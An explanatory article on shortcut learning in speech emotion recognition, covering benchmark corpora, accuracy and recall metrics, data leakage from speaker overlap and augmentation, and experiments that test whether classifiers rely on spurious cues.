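# Shortcut learning in speech emotion recognition

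## Speech emotion classifiers, their corpora and their scores

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the task of using a recording of speech to predict an emotion label such as "anger" or a rating such as arousal (how calm or active the voice sounds). The recording is usually a single utterance a few seconds long. Researchers collect a corpus of labelled recordings, train a classifier on part of it, and score the classifier on the rest. Intended uses include voice assistants, mental health care and the screening of emergency and customer service calls.

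Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that papers on the standard corpora routinely report accuracies above 90%, although such models do badly on unfamiliar speakers. One explanation is that the classifiers use shortcuts, which are cues that help predict the label in the training corpus but not in the conditions where people want to use the classifier. Possible shortcuts include an actor's voice, the sound of a microphone, the words of a sentence and the frequency of a label. The design of the corpus determines whether any of these cues can help. How much they contribute to a given score depends on the score that guessing would achieve.

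### From waveform to label

In one clip from RAVDESS, a corpus of acted speech, an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" in an angry voice. A computer stores the clip as a waveform, a list of sound-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings a second, a common rate in speech processing, three seconds of speech contain 48,000 readings. A single reading carries little information about emotion, so most systems first turn the waveform into features, a description that a classifier can use more easily.

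Older systems rely on hand-designed acoustic features. Software cuts a clip into frames tens of milliseconds long and measures pitch, loudness and the shape of the spectrum in each. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a dozen or so numbers that summarise the spectrum on a scale close to human hearing, are a standard choice. The software may then reduce each measurement to statistics over the whole clip, such as the mean and standard deviation of pitch, so that clips of any length give a vector of the same size. An angry clip will probably have a raised mean pitch, but an actor with a naturally high voice can produce the same mean while calm.

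A spectrogram keeps more of the detail. It is a picture of the sound, with time along one axis, frequency along the other and energy shown as brightness. Researchers feed spectrograms to networks built for images. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) traces this practice to the years after 2012, when researchers began to borrow networks already trained on photographs. One of the models that Baah-Mensah and Owusu test scales every spectrogram to 224 by 224 pixels.

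Since about 2020, the leading systems have started from a pre-trained encoder, a network trained on large amounts of speech and reused to supply features. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were trained to predict hidden stretches of audio from their surroundings, which requires no labels. OpenAI trained Whisper to transcribe speech. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 produces a vector of 768 numbers for roughly every 20 milliseconds of audio at each of 13 layers. In the configuration that Baah-Mensah and Owusu test, the encoder is frozen, and training changes only the weights used to average the 13 layers and a small network on top. Other researchers fine-tune the encoder too.

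Whatever features it uses, a classifier generally ends by computing a score for each emotion and outputting the label with the highest score, which should be "anger" in this example. Training adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. This procedure does not distinguish a feature that expresses anger from one that happens to accompany the label "anger" in this corpus.

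### Five corpora

A few corpora recur throughout the literature on shortcuts. They differ in whether speakers say the same sentences in every emotion and whether each speaker contributes the same number of utterances for each emotion. Both differences strongly affect what a classifier can exploit.

| Corpus | Speakers | Clips | Classes | Same sentences in every emotion? | Emotions balanced within each speaker? | Source of the label |
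|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS (speech) | 24 | 1,440 | 8 | Yes, two sentences | Yes, except half as many neutral clips | Emotion requested |
| EMO-DB | 10 | 535 | 7 | Yes, ten sentences | In the design, not in the usual release | Emotion requested, then a listening test |
| SAVEE | 4 | 480 | 7 | Only 3 of 15 | Yes, except twice as many neutral clips | Emotion requested |
| IEMOCAP (usual subset) | 10 | 5,531 | 4 | No | No | Majority of three evaluators |
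| MSP-Podcast 2.0 | Over 3,641 | 267,905 | 8 | No | No | Most frequent choice of at least five raters |

RAVDESS has the most regular design of the five corpora. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes recordings of 24 professional actors in Toronto, 12 men and 12 women, made in one studio with one type of microphone. Each actor spoke two sentences, twice each, in seven emotions at two intensities and in a neutral voice at one, which makes 60 clips per actor, eight for each emotion and four for neutral. Because the mix of labels is the same for every actor and both sentences, a classifier that used only the speaker's identity or only the sentence would do no better than one that ignored the recording. Knowing the speaker can still help when combined with other cues, for instance by showing whether a given pitch is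 high for that actor.

EMO-DB began with a similar design. In *A database of German emotional speech*, Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues (2005) recorded five women and five men in an anechoic (echo-absorbing) chamber, speaking ten everyday German sentences in anger, joy, sadness, fear, disgust, boredom and a neutral voice. Twenty listeners then judged the 817 recordings, and the version researchers have used for two decades contains only the 535 whose emotion at least 80% of the listeners recognised. Almost all the angry clips passed but almost half of the sad ones failed, so the emotion classes in the released corpus are no longer equal in size.

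The selection also made the task easier. Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025), in *EmoDB 2.0*, restored the ambiguous clips and trained a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap) on six speakers. Its input was the output of the second-to-last layer of a wav2vec 2.0 encoder already trained on emotional speech. On the other four speakers, the average recall per class was 0.89 for the clear clips alone and 0.83 when the test included the ambiguous ones.

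SAVEE comes from the University of Surrey, where four men, all postgraduates or researchers, each recorded 120 clips. According to *Corpus design*, the documentation from Surrey's CVSSP laboratory, the script assigned 15 sentences to each emotion, all taken from TIMIT, a corpus of read English sentences. Three are common to all emotions, two are specific to the emotion, and ten are ordinary sentences that differ from one emotion to the next. "Who authorized the unlimited expense account?" is one of the anger sentences. The emotions are balanced within each man, as in RAVDESS, but the words are not neutral. For two thirds of the clips in the six non-neutral emotions, a classifier that recognised the sentence could name the emotion without using tone of voice.

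IEMOCAP contains dialogue rather than isolated sentences. For *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) recorded about twelve hours of speech from five pairs of actors, each a man and a woman. The pairs performed three plays from memory and improvised on eight scenarios, each with a target emotion. In one scenario, an employee tries to calm a furious passenger whose luggage the airline has lost. Topic is therefore correlated with emotion, and because every pair performed the same plays, scripted lines recur across speakers. The labels come from three evaluators rather than the script. The evaluators watched the videos in order and labelled each turn, so a label may rest on a facial expression or an earlier remark that the audio clip does not contain. A single emotion won the vote in 74.6% of the 10,039 turns. From these, most researchers keep only neutral, sadness, anger and happiness,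 with "excited" merged into happiness, which leaves 5,531 clips: 1,708 neutral, 1,636 happy and about 1,100 for each of the other two.

MSP-Podcast is the only natural corpus in the table, meaning that its speech was not produced for a dataset. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten years of collection from 6,007 podcasts, which yielded 409 hours of speech. Software cut the podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds and discarded those with music, strong noise or several voices. Since most ordinary talk is neutral, the team used existing emotion models to rank the millions of remaining turns and sent those likely to be emotional to human raters. Neutral speech makes up 28% of the corpus. This procedure favours clips that earlier models found emotional, a bias the team tried to reduce by using many different models. The raters chose among eight emotions,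 or "other", and also scored valence (negative to positive), arousal and dominance from 1 to 7.

MSP-Podcast has grown across releases. Many current results use release 1.11, which contained 151,654 utterances according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026). That is a little over half the number in the final release. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 77,378 of the utterances in release 1.11 for a four-class task.

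### Accuracy, recall and chance

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 test clips into three classes. The rows below give the true label, the columns the classifier's output.

| | Output: neutral | Output: anger | Output: sadness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: neutral | 54 | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| True: anger | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| True: sadness | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all clips that the classifier gets right, here (54 + 18 + 2)/100, or 74%.

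The recall of a class is the share of its clips that the classifier labels correctly. Here it is 54/60 = 90% for neutral, 18/30 = 60% for anger and 2/10 = 20% for sadness. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of these, (90 + 60 + 20)/3 = 56.7%. Ten sad clips count as much as sixty neutral ones, so the low recall for sadness lowers UAR much more than it lowers accuracy.

Recall ignores false alarms. Precision measures them: it is the share of a given output that is correct, 54/74 for neutral, 18/21 for anger and 2/5 for sadness. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision $P$ and recall $R$,

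$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which gives 0.806, 0.706 and 0.267. Macro-F1 averages the three with equal weight and comes to 59.3%. The organisers of the 2024 challenge on MSP-Podcast ranked entries by this measure, as the challenge entry *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) explains, on a test set with balanced emotions.

In the same example, a program that always outputs "neutral" would have an accuracy of 60%, a UAR of 33.3% and a macro-F1 of 25%. The chance level for UAR with $K$ classes is $1/K$, however unequal the classes are. That is 12.5% for the eight classes of RAVDESS, 14.3% for the seven of EMO-DB and SAVEE, and 25% for four classes. Uniform guessing also gives an accuracy of $1/K$, but a constant answer can score higher when the classes are unequal. Always answering "neutral" would give an accuracy of 30.9% on the usual IEMOCAP subset and 25% on SAVEE.

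The distinction between accuracy and UAR can change how a result is interpreted. Baah-Mensah and Owusu found that one network reached 25.00% accuracy on SAVEE speakers absent from training, which they describe as approaching the chance level of 14.3%. Always choosing the most common emotion would give the same accuracy. However, the network's UAR of 21.07% was above 14.3%, which shows that it had kept a little information about the emotions.

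Papers use the names of these metrics inconsistently. Many SER papers call plain accuracy "weighted accuracy", because it equals the average of the class recalls weighted by class size, and call UAR "unweighted accuracy". *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues, 2023) follows this usage. Elsewhere, "weighted accuracy" means a score whose weights give every class equal influence. A reader therefore has to check the formula, or the class sizes if no formula is given, before comparing two papers.

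IEMOCAP scores can be hard to compare fairly even when they use the same metric, because the corpus has no official test set. Antoniou and colleagues found that researchers differ over which emotions to keep, whether to use the scripted dialogue, and whether test speakers may also appear in training. They retrained one model whose developers had reported 73.7% accuracy after leaving out the "happy" clips and letting speakers overlap. With those clips restored and the test speakers kept out of training, it scored 63.8%. The figures do not show how much each change contributed to the ten-point drop.

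Classifier scores can also be compared with those of human listeners. People who heard the RAVDESS speech clips without the video chose the intended emotion 58% of the time at normal intensity and 67% at strong intensity, even though Livingstone and Russo accepted "calm" for neutral and vice versa. For SAVEE, CVSSP's *Subjective evaluation* gives the figure as 66.5%. A classifier with 90% accuracy on these corpora far outperforms the listeners. This alone does not discredit the classifier, since it has trained on hundreds of labelled clips from the same corpus and the listeners had almost no practice. But the gap does suggest that the classifier has learned regularities that ordinary listeners do not use, which could be genuine acoustic habits of acted emotion or peculiarities of the corpus.

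Scores are much lower on natural speech. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared 43 audio models on MSP-Podcast and then tuned the five best. The highest-scoring model, a wav2vec 2.0 model previously trained on the same corpus, reached a UAR of 65.0% on four emotions, where chance is 25%.

### Which corpora researchers use

In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) examined what SER researchers say their work is for and what data they use. They drew a random sample from 959 papers in established speech and machine learning venues and ended with 88 that were about SER. IEMOCAP appeared in 40.9% of them, EMO-DB in 17.0%, RAVDESS in 9.1%, and three other corpora in 6.8% each. MSP-Podcast appeared in fewer than five papers. More than a third of the papers used no corpora other than these six, four of which consist of acted speech.

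The papers' most common aim was to make voice assistants and other interactive systems respond better to their users, but none of the six corpora was built for that. Sixteen papers cited health care, mostly mental health, where the speaker's actual state matters. Three of these used only recordings collected for the purpose, and two used SUSAS, a corpus of speech under stress. The other eleven tested their systems on speech that was almost entirely acted. IEMOCAP would suit entertainment applications fairly well, since films and games also consist of performed emotion, but only two of the 16 papers that relied on IEMOCAP alone mentioned entertainment.

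Wong and colleagues concede that research data need not mirror deployment exactly, and that a common benchmark lets researchers compare methods. Their sample is small and stops in 2024, so it may understate a more recent move towards MSP-Podcast. Still, a mismatch between research data and deployment can hide shortcuts. A cue may be a legitimate way to recognise emotion in the performances of ten actors in a Los Angeles studio, yet be useless for a patient on the telephone. If a paper names such patients as its purpose but tests only on the actors, its results cannot show whether the classifier relies on cues of this kind.

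## What counts as a shortcut, and what a fall in accuracy proves

A classifier can fail on unfamiliar speech for many reasons, and relying on a shortcut is only one of them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark but fails in more demanding conditions, such as real use. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes.

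People decided that shape was the right answer; nothing in the training pictures marked it as such. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Likewise, someone has to say what a classifier that uses a label such as "anger" is for, and a cue counts as a shortcut only relative to that purpose.

A survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines this formally. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. A corpus can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given classifier does not use. Some of these correlations also hold outside the corpus, while others arise from how people collected the data. For example, angry people probably swear more than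 calm people in general, but a question about an expense account is linked to anger only because of SAVEE's script.

According to the same survey, models tend to learn a spurious cue when it is less noisy than the relevant features. This is a real risk in emotion recognition because a speaker or sentence is usually much easier to identify than an emotion. Even human listeners often missed the intended emotion in RAVDESS.

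Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a rule fits the training clips but fails on held-out clips from the same corpus. An ordinary test on held-out clips does not reveal a shortcut, because those clips contain the same cue as the training clips.

Leakage is a fault in the test rather than in the rule a model has learned. In some of the papers that Baah-Mensah and Owusu audited, researchers made pitch-shifted and time-stretched copies of their clips before splitting the corpus, so altered copies of training utterances could end up in the test set. Leakage can also make a shortcut raise test accuracy. If the same people speak in the training and test sets, a model can score well using a rule it memorised for those people.

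Ordinary distribution shift can also lower accuracy. A telephone line removes part of the spectrum and traffic noise masks a quiet voice, so a classifier that uses the right features may no longer be able to measure them. Two corpora may also use different definitions for the same label. If "anger" means the emotion an actor was asked for in one corpus and the emotion listeners heard in another, a classifier can correctly apply the rule it learned and still score lower. Leakage, distribution shift, label disagreement and shortcuts can all produce a high score in-domain and a low one elsewhere.

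### Two ways a cue can help

Let $Y$ be the emotion label, $C$ a cue such as the speaker or the corpus, and $A$ the acoustic features that carry the emotion. The cue predicts the label by itself if, for some values,

$$P(Y=y \mid C=c) \neq P(Y=y).$$

In a clear example from research on detecting depression from speech, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, combined five corpora with 590 speakers in total. A quarter of the speakers were depressed, but the share ranged from 11% in one Mandarin corpus to 52% in the Italian one. Knowing only that a recording came from the Italian corpus would therefore raise the estimated probability of depression from 25% to 52%.

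To measure how much this knowledge is worth, Polak and colleagues imagine a predictor that gives every speaker in corpus $k$ the same score, namely the share $p_k$ of depressed speakers there. Its AUC is the probability that a random depressed speaker gets a higher score than a random speaker without depression, with ties counting half. If corpus $k$ has $P_k$ depressed speakers and $N_k$ others, and $P$ and $N$ are the totals, then

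$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{corpus}} = \frac{\sum_{p_j>p_k} P_j N_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{p_j=p_k} P_j N_k}{PN}.$$

Across the five corpora, the predictor scores 0.697 without using any sound, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Keeping the test speakers out of training does not prevent this, because they still come from the same five corpora. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

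A cue can also help when it carries no information about the label alone. In that case

$$P(Y \mid C) = P(Y), \quad\text{but}\quad P(Y \mid A, C) \neq P(Y \mid A).$$

Suppose a man's voice averages 120 Hz when he is calm and 180 Hz when he is angry, a woman's averages 180 Hz when calm and 260 Hz when angry, and each of them is angry in half of their clips. Knowing only who is speaking, or only that the pitch is 180 Hz, leaves the probability of anger at 1/2, but if the man speaks at 180 Hz, he is angry. A classifier could memorise this mapping for both speakers and be right every time, but the mapping would not apply to a third person whose calm voice averages 150 Hz. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suspect this kind of memorisation in corpora where every actor performs every emotion.

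In a balanced dataset like RAVDESS, a speaker's identity alone doesn't predict the emotion label, but a classifier can still memorise how each actor sounds when angry.

### Normal pitch, emotional words and podcast topics

The 180 Hz example raises a difficulty for the definition, because a good classifier should also use a speaker's normal pitch to judge whether their voice is raised. It could do this for anyone, for example by subtracting the average pitch of the person's earlier speech, and this rule would transfer to new people. A classifier that has stored separate thresholds for ten actors also uses normal pitch, but its rule fails on an eleventh. The shortcut is therefore the memorised rule, not the acoustic measurement, and removing a list of "speaker features" from the input would take away information that both classifiers use.

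It is harder to decide whether reliance on emotional words is a shortcut, because the answer depends on the classifier's purpose. "I hate you" is evidence of anger in most conversations, so a voice assistant that uses the words may be doing what its makers want. The same reliance undermines a claim that the classifier recognises emotion from tone of voice, and it would cause errors in a system meant for people who say angry things as a joke. An experiment can show that a classifier uses words, but not whether that use is a shortcut. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) describes one such experiment, in which a neutral-sounding synthetic voice reads out the transcripts, so any remaining success must come from the text.

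Topic works in a similar way. Suppose that most podcast clips about bereavement are sad, and that a classifier has learned to label clips on that subject as sad. It may do well on next year's episodes, and someone searching a podcast archive for sad passages would have little reason to object, but the rule would be useless on a customer service line.

Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, discuss the same tension in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two clips come from one person. They measure the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. It was 0.11% when matching pairs came from the same recording and 0.69% when they came from different recordings, with the non-matching pairs unchanged. The operator of a voice login may not mind if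 a familiar microphone contributes to the decision, but they argue that a scientific claim about recognising speakers needs the harder test, with different recordings. By the same reasoning, a topic-based classifier could be useful for podcasts but poor evidence that a computer can detect sadness in a voice.

### Association, encoding and use

Evidence for a shortcut comes in three grades. The weakest is association, where the cue predicts the label in the corpus, alone or together with other features. The second is encoding, where the cue can be recovered from the classifier's internal features. The strongest is use, which an experimenter tests for by changing the cue, keeping the emotion fixed and checking whether the predictions change.

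A network does not always come to depend on an association in its training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquid. In each training set, one kind always occurred with a particular background sound. They then tested each network on clips of that kind with and without the background, leaving the other test clips unchanged. For liquid, which had always come with a woman's voice, the average of the recall on liquid and the recall on everything else fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the voice was missing. Applause, birds and cars showed smaller but significant falls. For dogs, which had always come with the sound of a clock, the score was 0.791 with the clock and 0.797 without it, so the network had not come to depend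 on the clock.

To test whether a model encodes a cue, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the cue from the model's features. The probes of Polak and colleagues identified the right corpus for 97.5% to 99.8% of speakers; always choosing the largest corpus would have been right for 27.5%. This shows that the information was available to a depression classifier, but not that the classifier used it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that text models can encode information that is no use for their task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still predicted tense from one such model's features with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same model trained on mixed tenses.

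Much of this information came from pre-trained word vectors, the numerical descriptions of words that the model started training with. When random vectors replaced them, the probe's accuracy for a comparable model dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similar caution applies to emotion classifiers built on a frozen encoder such as wav2vec 2.0. If the encoder's features identify the speaker, they did so before anyone supplied an emotion label, and the small network on top may or may not use that information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing a property from the features and checking whether the predictions change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) warns that current language models, too, may not use a property that a probe can detect.

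The clearest demonstrations that speech classifiers use shortcuts come from a different task, voice anti-spoofing, in which a classifier decides whether a clip is genuine human speech or a fake made by speech synthesis or voice conversion. In 2023, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues planted artefacts in a standard anti-spoofing corpus in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*. For example, they added white noise to every genuine training clip and to none of the fakes. At test time they either kept the noise in the genuine clips or moved it to the fakes. They also did the reverse, planting the artefact in the fake training clips. Sahidullah and colleagues, largely the same team, later added a condition that left the training clips unaltered and put the artefact in every test clip.

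The table gives equal error rates for a Gaussian mixture model, a classical statistical classifier. Its rate on the original corpus was 7.9%. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate near 100% means the classifier labels nearly every genuine clip as fake and nearly every fake clip as genuine.

| Artefact | Planted in one class, same class at test | Planted in one class, other class at test | Not planted, added to all test clips |
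|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 52.6% |
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 97.9–100.0% | 44.8% |
| Silencing of pauses | 0.6–2.4% | 81.7–90.5% | 65.1% |
| µ-law coding (telephone-style compression) | 0.4% | 78.8–82.0% | 8.3% |
| Change of loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% | 8.7% |

The µ-law row most clearly separates reliance on a cue from other causes of error. Applying the coding to all test clips barely affected the classifier, so the coding did not hide whatever distinguishes real speech from fake. But when the coding had marked one class in training, moving it to the other class in testing reversed most of the decisions. The loudness row shows that a classifier can nearly ignore a cue even when it is perfectly associated with one class. Reliance also varies with the classifier. When Sahidullah and colleagues trained AASIST, a neural network, with an augmentation method called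 RawBoost, switching the µ-law coding between classes produced error rates of only 1.6% to 2.3%, while switching the noise still produced error rates above 99%.

Even a classifier with no planted cue fell to chance (52.6%) when white noise covered all the test clips, so a fall that large does not by itself prove that a classifier learned a shortcut. An older shortcut may have contributed, because genuine and fake speech in the corpus already differed somewhat in noise, but this result alone can't show whether it did.

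An artefact such as noise is easy to add to an emotional clip because the voice is still a real recording. Changing the speaker without changing the emotion is much harder. The nearest attempt comes from privacy research. Gaznepoglu and Peters (2025), in *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?*, split IEMOCAP clips into content, pitch and a speaker embedding (a vector that summarises a voice), then resynthesised the speech. An existing emotion classifier had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 71.1% on the original clips. After resynthesis with each speaker's own embedding, its UAR was 59.1% with one kind of content features and 53.5% with another. Replacing the speaker lowered these scores by a further 2.9 and 8.3 points.

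Most of the damage thus came from the resynthesis, not the change of speaker. Even the rest is ambiguous, because Gaznepoglu and Peters found that speaker embeddings contain some information about emotion. Conversely, Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization*, could partly recognise speakers from the features of emotion classifiers alone.

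Some researchers assume that emotion survives voice conversion. In *CO-VADA* (2025), a method for reducing bias in emotion classifiers, a clip converted to another person's voice keeps the original's emotion label. A test of whether a classifier uses speaker identity would need listeners to confirm that label, as well as a control for the converter's own artefacts. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) suggests converting both the clips on which a detector seems sensitive to the speaker and those on which it seems stable, then comparing how much its scores change. Both sets pass through the same converter, so artefacts alone should not produce a large difference between them.

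### From a fall in accuracy to a shortcut

Because tests of use are difficult, the case for shortcuts in emotion classifiers often rests on scores alone. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The classifier scores well on held-out clips from its training corpus.
2. Its score falls on a new corpus.
3. The task is the same in both corpora.
4. Features that express emotion would have transferred.
5. Therefore the classifier relied on a shortcut.

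A good in-domain score may be inflated. If altered copies of training clips leaked into the test set, that leak explains part of the later fall in accuracy. The choice of clips can also raise the in-domain score. The usual release of EMO-DB, for example, leaves out clips that listeners found ambiguous.

The size of the fall also depends on how high the new score could have been. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) separates the harm done by a shift from the difficulty of the new data using an oracle, a predictor derived from the new data, whose score serves as the upper limit. On MSP-Podcast, the best model that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested had a UAR of only 65.0%. A classifier that scored 90% on acted speech and 50% on MSP-Podcast would have lost 40 points, but it would score only 15 points below that model.

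The task often may not stay the same from one corpus to another, because corpora differ in what their labels record. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used an Italian acted corpus in which every clip was labelled with both the intended emotion and the emotion most listeners perceived. The best UAR was 82.5% for intended emotion and 74.6% for perceived emotion, although the speakers, microphones and sentences were identical and each classifier was trained on the kind of label it was tested on.

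The weakest premise is that emotional features would have transferred. Noise or a poor telephone line can mask these features, as apparently happened to the signs of fake speech in the anti-spoofing experiments. Emotion may also sound different in different settings. An actor asked to sound angry may shout, while an angry podcast guest may speak slowly and quietly. A classifier that learned to detect shouting would have learned something real about anger, but only part of it. Calling that a shortcut is partly a matter of taste, but it is a different fault from memorising ten actors.

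One could try to divide the fall among its causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this with census records and satellite images. Let $R_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the average error on input $x$ under the old and new data, and let $S$ be a distribution of inputs that are common in both. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

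$$\underbrace{E_S[R_{\text{old}}]-E_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{same inputs, different labels}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}]-E_S[R_{\text{new}}]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

This would narrow the search but not end it, because a shortcut could contribute to any of the terms. Clips in which the cue and the emotion conflict might become more common, the cue might go with different labels, or the speakers might be new. The method also requires inputs that could plausibly have come from either dataset. Speech corpora may contain few such inputs if a probe can tell the corpora apart as reliably as it did for Polak and colleagues.

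Even if all four premises held, the argument would not identify the cue. How strongly a fall supports a shortcut depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{fall} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{fall} \mid \text{no shortcut})}.$$

If noise, harder clips and different labels would lower the accuracy of almost any classifier, a fall in accuracy is about as likely without a shortcut as with one, so it is weak evidence. A stable score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because the actors in two corpora may share the same theatrical habits. Geirhos and colleagues ask that a good out-of-domain test have a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. A new emotion corpus with another kind of label may well fail the second requirement.

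Their general advice is not to credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. That is a sound reason to doubt a claim of 90% accuracy, but it does not justify inferring a particular shortcut from a low score.

Identifying the cause of a fall in accuracy takes a controlled comparison. With WavLM features, Polak and colleagues' depression classifiers had an AUC 0.206 higher when all five corpora appeared in both training and test than when the test corpus was new. The team then removed speakers until about 19% were depressed in every corpus, and the gap shrank to 0.023. Removing about as many speakers without changing each corpus's share of depressed speakers left the gap at 0.209. Smaller samples therefore cannot explain the change, which suggests that differing rates of depression across the corpora were a major cause of the gap. With only 454 speakers left,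 the estimate of 0.023 is rough (interval −0.067 to 0.115), and some of the gap may remain.

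## Speaker identity

In a speaker-overlapping split, the same people speak in the training and test sets, whereas a speaker-independent split keeps every test speaker out of training. In 2004, *Detecting User Engagement in Everyday Conversations* reported 75% accuracy for five emotions on acted speech from familiar speakers but lower accuracy on spontaneous speech from new speakers, and warned against expecting 75% in real use. A 2023 review of work on IEMOCAP by Antoniou and colleagues still listed nearly as many results from overlapping splits as from speaker-independent ones.

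In the balanced acted corpora, speaker identity alone barely predicts the label. Any gain from having the same speakers in the training and test sets must therefore come from combining the voice with other cues, or from test clips that closely resemble particular training clips.

### Two actors at 220 Hz

Suppose a corpus has two actors, Jonas and Marta, who each record half of their clips in a neutral voice and half in an angry one. Jonas's pitch averages 160 Hz when he is neutral and 220 Hz when he is angry, while Marta's averages 220 Hz and 300 Hz. An average pitch of 220 Hz therefore indicates anger in Jonas but neutral speech in Marta.

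A classifier given only the speaker's identity labels 50% of the clips correctly. One given only the pitch gets 75%, because it can label the clips at 160 and 300 Hz but has to guess at 220 Hz. A classifier given both can set a threshold of 190 Hz for Jonas and 260 Hz for Marta and label every clip correctly.

A third actor, Lena, averages 200 Hz when neutral and 270 Hz when angry. If the network treats her voice like Jonas's, it labels all her clips as angry and scores 50%. If it treats her voice like Marta's, it scores 100%. Speaker-independent results can therefore vary widely between held-out speakers, so an average over four or ten of them is imprecise.

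### Three leaks

Baah-Mensah and Owusu name three practices that let a classifier benefit from the test speakers: random splits, augmentation before splitting, and normalisation with the test speakers' statistics.

A random split assigns clips to the training and test sets regardless of speaker. If 80% of RAVDESS goes into training, each actor contributes about 48 training clips and 12 test clips, which is plenty for learning thresholds like Jonas's. The RAVDESS actors also recorded everything twice, so about 80% of the test clips have a second take in the training set, with the same voice, words and emotion. A classifier can label such a clip correctly by matching it to the other take, without having learned anything general about how that actor expresses anger.

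Augmentation, which adds altered copies of clips, creates much closer matches between training and test clips unless researchers set the test clips aside first. In *An Ensemble 1D-CNN-LSTM-GRU Model with Data Augmentation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2021) enlarged whole corpora, taking RAVDESS from 1,440 clips to 7,200, SAVEE from 480 to 1,920 and EMO-DB from 535 to 2,140. According to Baah-Mensah and Owusu, they made the random 80/20 split afterwards.

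If each recording exists in $m$ versions and a share $q$ of all versions goes into training, the chance that a given test clip has at least one sibling there is about

$$1-(1-q)^{m-1}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, this is 99.8% for RAVDESS, which has five versions of each clip, and 99.2% for SAVEE and EMO-DB, which have four. Ahmed and colleagues found that augmentation raised accuracy by 3% to 32%. Some of that gain may be genuine, since more varied training data can also help a classifier on new recordings, but it is impossible to tell how much when nearly every test clip has another version in the training data.

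*EmoFormer* (Hasan, Nigar and colleagues, 2025) combined a convolutional network with a transformer and tested it on EARS, a corpus of recordings from 107 people in an anechoic chamber (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The main experiment used 749 recordings, one from each person in each of seven emotions. The paper reports that the training set was augmented, but it lists 2,621 training samples and 1,124 test samples, a total of 3,745, which is exactly five times 749. The test set alone is larger than the original collection, so it must contain altered copies.

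With MFCC features, EmoFormer had an F1 score of 0.41 without augmentation and 0.83 with it. Each person recorded each emotion only once, so without augmentation, no test clip has the same speaker and emotion as a training clip. Recognising the speaker could even mislead the network, because all of that person's training clips have other labels. With augmentation, about 99% of test clips have another version of the same recording in the training set, with the same voice and label. The larger training set probably explains some of the improvement, but hardly all of it.

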